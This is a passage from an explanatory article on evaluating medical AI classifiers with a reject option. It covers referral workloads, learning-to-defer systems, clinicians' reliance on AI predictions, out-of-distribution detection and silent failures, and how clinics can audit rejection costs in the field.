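If the system refers 100 patients every weekday, 20 are still waiting on Monday night, 40 on Tuesday night and 100 by Friday night, for a total of 300 nights of waiting.

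| Referrals per day | Cost of reviews per week | Cost of waiting per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60** | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| **80** | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| **100** | 150 | 60 | 210 |

Going from 60 to 80 referrals a day adds 100 referrals a week at a cost of 0.3 each. Going from 80 to 100 a day adds another 100 a week at an average cost of 0.9 each. The first referral on Monday costs 0.3, but the hundredth that day costs 1.3 because it leaves one more patient waiting on each of the next five nights.

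The accept-or-reject rule compares the penalties for one input at a time, so it can't account for a queue. An analyst can partly correct for this by estimating the penalty for an additional rejection at the expected workload. This correction can change which system is better. In the earlier comparison, system A was better than system B when the penalty for a needless rejection was 0.3, but worse when it was 0.9. A clinic that loses a dermatologist might therefore need to change its classifier as well as its threshold.

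Methods with equal accuracy can also create very different workloads for doctors. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two methods for finding fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Both reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96, but one deferred 36% of patients to a doctor and the other 69%, a difference of 330 referrals per 1,000 patients.

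Rejected inputs may also take longer to review than others. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied a system that removes empty pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and defers doubtful ones to people. They assume that a difficult picture takes a person 5 to 10 seconds and an easy one takes 1 second. They estimate that deferring about 1,000 of 109,000 pictures a month reduces the workload from 302 hours to at most 3.

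The 302-hour figure seems to assume 10 seconds for every picture, including the easy ones. If each easy picture took 1 second, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours. The system would still save roughly 90% of that time, but this would be 30 hours a month rather than 299.

### Who takes the rejected case

Rejecting a case helps only if the person who handles it next is more likely than the model to get it right. CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate at each level of the AI's confidence. Training requires the AI's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's reading of the image and the true diagnosis for each case (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

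Suppose an AI's scores are calibrated probabilities of disease. At a score of 0.7 it predicts disease, at 0.3 it predicts no disease, and it is right 70% of the time in both cases. If clinicians are right on 85% of the first group and 65% of the second, deferring to them raises accuracy in the first group and lowers it in the second. A rule based only on the AI's chance of being wrong would treat both groups the same.

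On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with commonly used clinical workflows, without missing any true positives. In simulations where the AI could decide some cases alone, clinicians had two-thirds fewer cases to read.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a similar result for liver scarring, where a combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. Radiologists were better than the model at diagnosing cirrhosis but worse at diagnosing early scarring, so the value of a referral depended on the stage of the disease.

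Evaluating the system and the clinician together improves on a fixed rejection penalty because the result directly includes the clinician's mistakes. But CoDoC's tests used only historical data and hypothetical workflows, and the clinicians had read the images without knowing that a system might defer to them. Dvijotham and Cemgil acknowledge that hospitals and manufacturers would still have to learn how clinicians interact with such a system.

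### How people decide when a system declines

Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether an animal was present in 80 photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The model had deferred on all of them. Participants saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about half of them.

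Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suspect that participants expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

People also did worse on the photographs that the model misclassified. When participants couldn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about what they would get by guessing.

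An analyst who sets the rejection penalty from reviewers' average accuracy could therefore set it much too low. In the data that Bondi and colleagues used to choose the deferral rule, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time, so they made about 4 mistakes per 100 pictures. The experiment's participants made about 40 per 100 on the deferred pictures. Part of that gap arose because the participants had little training and the researchers included more of the model's mistakes than its deferred pictures normally contain.

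The effect of a message was less encouraging in a later experiment. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician chose treatments for nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, described in an online survey. A patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own standard treatment.

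Every clinician handled the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see only some of them. The second group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

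These are the treatment decisions on the conditions for which the system was set to withhold its prediction:

| | Correct decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| **AI's prediction shown** | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| **AI defers** | 55% | 42% | 41% |

(Missed treatments are a share of the conditions that patients had, and unnecessary treatments a share of those they didn't have.)

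Deferring brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 11 more treatments per 100 than on their own. That increase was statistically significant, while the drop in correct decisions from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this illness, failing to treat may do more harm than treating needlessly.

Showing these mostly wrong predictions led to 50 wrong treatment decisions per 100, and deferring led to 45. If only wrong decisions carry a penalty, deferring reduced the total penalty by only a tenth, before counting anyone's time. The skin-condition table's rejection penalty of 0.5 assumes that rejecting an inlier the classifier would have misnamed halves the penalty. The right figure for a skin clinic could be quite different, but it can't be determined from the classifier's test results.

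The two experiments differ in what people saw when the system deferred. In the Serengeti study, each photograph had only one question, so people saw no answer from the system. In the hospital study, clinicians could still see the AI's predictions for some conditions but not others. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily, or that clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. However, every clinician in the second group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not mean the condition was absent.

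Experience with decision-support tools may reduce these errors. Clinicians who had never used such a tool missed 13 more treatments per 100 after a deferral than without AI, while those who had used one missed only 2 more. The cause is uncertain because the analysis was exploratory and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may also explain part of the change from that baseline. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups.

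### Trust and reliance

A loss of trust isn't always harmful, though the skin-condition penalties treat it as if it were. If a system often confuses two rashes, a doctor who notices should rely on it less for those rashes. The harm comes from following wrong predictions or ignoring right ones, and a count of the system's errors doesn't measure either.

Researchers can measure reliance by comparing the decisions people make with and without seeing a model's prediction. Bondi and colleagues found that showing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 8 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.6 points when people were unsure of their own answer and 4.5 when they were confident.

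This reliance did more harm than good. Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. The researchers' explanation is that people already agreed with most of the model's correct predictions, which left more room to sway them towards the wrong ones.

How often a doctor agrees with an AI is, alone, a poor measure of dependence on it. *Practical Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Glaucoma Diagnosis* divided each doctor's disagreements with the AI by their agreements and treated a low ratio as a sign of dependence. The ratios for four doctors ranged from 3.36% to 5.54% and did not track their accuracy. Four doctors are too few for a general conclusion, and the ratio cannot distinguish a doctor who copies the AI from one who would have reached the same diagnosis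 alone.

The penalty for an accepted error depends on how much users rely on the predictions. In the hospital study, clinicians made 38 wrong decisions per 100 without AI and 50 when they saw the mostly wrong predictions, so the predictions caused about 12 more. If the clinicians had followed the AI completely, they would have made about 89. The same errors can therefore cause much more harm in one workplace than in another. A reject option might increase reliance if users check accepted predictions less carefully because they expect the system to reject doubtful cases.

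### Inputs that the test doesn't contain

A test includes only the outliers its designers could collect. The skin-condition cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, where medical assistants took the photographs. A person who photographs a rash at home may use worse lighting or a more unusual angle. Guha Roy and colleagues also removed patients with more than one condition, but a real patient may have eczema and a rare disease in the same photograph, which doesn't fit either row of the penalty table.

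Guha Roy and colleagues think their results may underestimate performance in use, because a working system would also meet rare conditions it had already seen in training. A single network's AUROC rose from 73.1% with 17 rare conditions in training to 79.4% with all 68, with no sign of levelling off.

Even a perfect outlier detector would miss many of a classifier's mistakes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated one by using the true labels to reject every outlier and accept every inlier. In more than half of their 18 experiments with pictures of new classes as outliers, the perfect detector let through over 7% of the classifier's mistakes, all on familiar classes. It did worse still when the outliers were altered pictures of familiar classes, because it also rejected many that the classifier would have got right.

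Altered pictures are hard to label because there is no natural point at which they become outliers. Guérin and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 93.7% of a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Brightening the pictures by increasing amounts lowered its accuracy to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A washed-out photograph of a frog is still an inlier, even if the classifier will probably get it wrong.

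Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging a detector by whether it rejects the classifier's mistakes, wherever the input comes from. They compared six detectors in 54 settings and found that the best at spotting outliers was not always the best at spotting mistakes. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts their definition. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, also treats outlier detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting mistakes.

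A penalty table answers part of this criticism because it counts accepted errors on inliers. A perfect outlier detector would have an AUROC of 100% on the 1,000 species photographs, but the classifier would still misname 160 of the 800 inliers, for an average penalty of 0.160 per photograph. The two approaches disagree about rejecting an inlier that the classifier would have got wrong. Guérin and colleagues count this as a success, while the skin-condition table gives it a penalty of 0.5 because someone still has to deal with the patient.

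Neither approach helps if the test contains no degraded images. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested how much this matters. A silent failure is a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, which a reject option would let through. The researchers tested nine ways of scoring confidence on four kinds of medical image. They blurred, brightened or otherwise corrupted some images, took others from a different source such as another hospital, and held back some subtypes of disease from training. These are the results for the ordinary confidence score, measured by AURC, the average selective risk:

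| Images | Like the training data | Corrupted | New source | Unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chest X-rays** | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | Not tested |
| **Skin lesions** | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| **Cells under a microscope** | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | Not tested |
| **Lung nodules** | 6.7% | 8.2% | Not tested | 12.1% |

The skin lesion result is the most worrying. The classifier had only two classes, benign and malignant, so lesions of an unseen subtype still belonged to a class it had learned. A test that sorted inputs by class would count them as inliers. Yet the average selective risk rose from 0.5% to 49.3%, so rejecting the least confident predictions gave almost no protection.

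None of the nine scores reliably prevented silent failures. Their ranking also changed between sites. One score was the best of the nine on skin lesions from a cancer centre in New York but did poorly on those from a hospital in Barcelona. A cost comparison at one hospital may therefore favour the wrong system for another. The remedy is to repeat the comparison with images from each kind of site and camera the system will be used with, and to report the worst result as well as the average.

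### What a rough cost score can still do

A simple table can still show a trade-off, because the counts behind it can be converted directly into workload. At an outlier recall of 0.8, system A rejects 36% of all inputs. At 0.9 it rejects 52%. A dermatologist who can review 80 referrals a day could therefore support a clinic with about 222 cases a day at the first setting, but only about 153 at the second. The clinic can weigh that drop in capacity against the 20 outliers and 25 errors per 1,000 cases that the stricter setting catches, without first agreeing on the cost of a referral.

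Evaluators can also use the table to rule out a system, whatever the penalties, if a rival does at least as well on all three kinds of mistake. Because mistakes differ in severity and sites differ from one another, the rival should pass the same test within each risk group and at each site. Few systems will pass everywhere, but the rival's failures show where to look more closely.

A rough score can also save measurement effort. The choice between systems A and B switches when a needless rejection costs about 0.76 times as much as an accepted error. If a short trial at a clinic puts this ratio between 0.3 and 0.6, a more precise figure wouldn't change the decision. A range of 0.6 to 0.9 includes the switching point, so the clinic would have a reason to keep measuring.

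### Checking the table in the field

The figures that a table has to assume are mostly things a clinic could record:

| Measurement | What to record | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Referral outcomes** | Final diagnosis, the reviewer's first answer, and whether the patient attended | The penalty for a rejection |
| **Harm by severity** | What happened to patients with a wrong or missed diagnosis, by risk group | Equal penalties within a cell |
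| **Workload** | Referrals per day, minutes per review, and days of waiting | A fixed cost for every rejection |
| **Outlier share** | True diagnoses for a random sample of all patients, repeated every few months | The mix of cases behind the chosen threshold |

Harm from missed outliers is the hardest of these to measure, because the system accepted those cases and perhaps nobody checked them. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them with rare conditions, and the system accepts 500 patients with common conditions and 16 with rare ones. If dermatologists re-examine a random 200 of the 516 accepted cases, they can expect to find about 6 missed outliers. If 7% of the misses are high-risk, as in the skin-condition test set, the sample will contain fewer than one high-risk miss on average. The clinic would need a much larger audit, or one that oversamples accepted cases with high outlier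 scores and corrects the totals for the oversampling.

Measuring how much doctors rely on the system requires an experiment. For a random sample of patients, doctors could record a provisional diagnosis before they see the system's output. This would show how often a prediction or a rejection changes their minds, and whether the change is an improvement. Recording a provisional diagnosis may itself make doctors more careful, so the clinic should also compare these patients' final diagnoses with those of patients for whom doctors skip this step.

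The outlier share can drift unnoticed, and the rejection rate alone doesn't reliably show it. If the outlier share rises from 20% to 40%, system A, with its recall of 0.8, rejects 47% of all inputs instead of 36%. But the rate would also reach 47% if the outlier share stayed at 20% and blurrier photographs made the system reject 39% of inliers instead of 25%. The first change calls for a new threshold and perhaps more dermatologists, and the second for better photographs. A clinic can tell which change occurred only by finding out what conditions the patients had.
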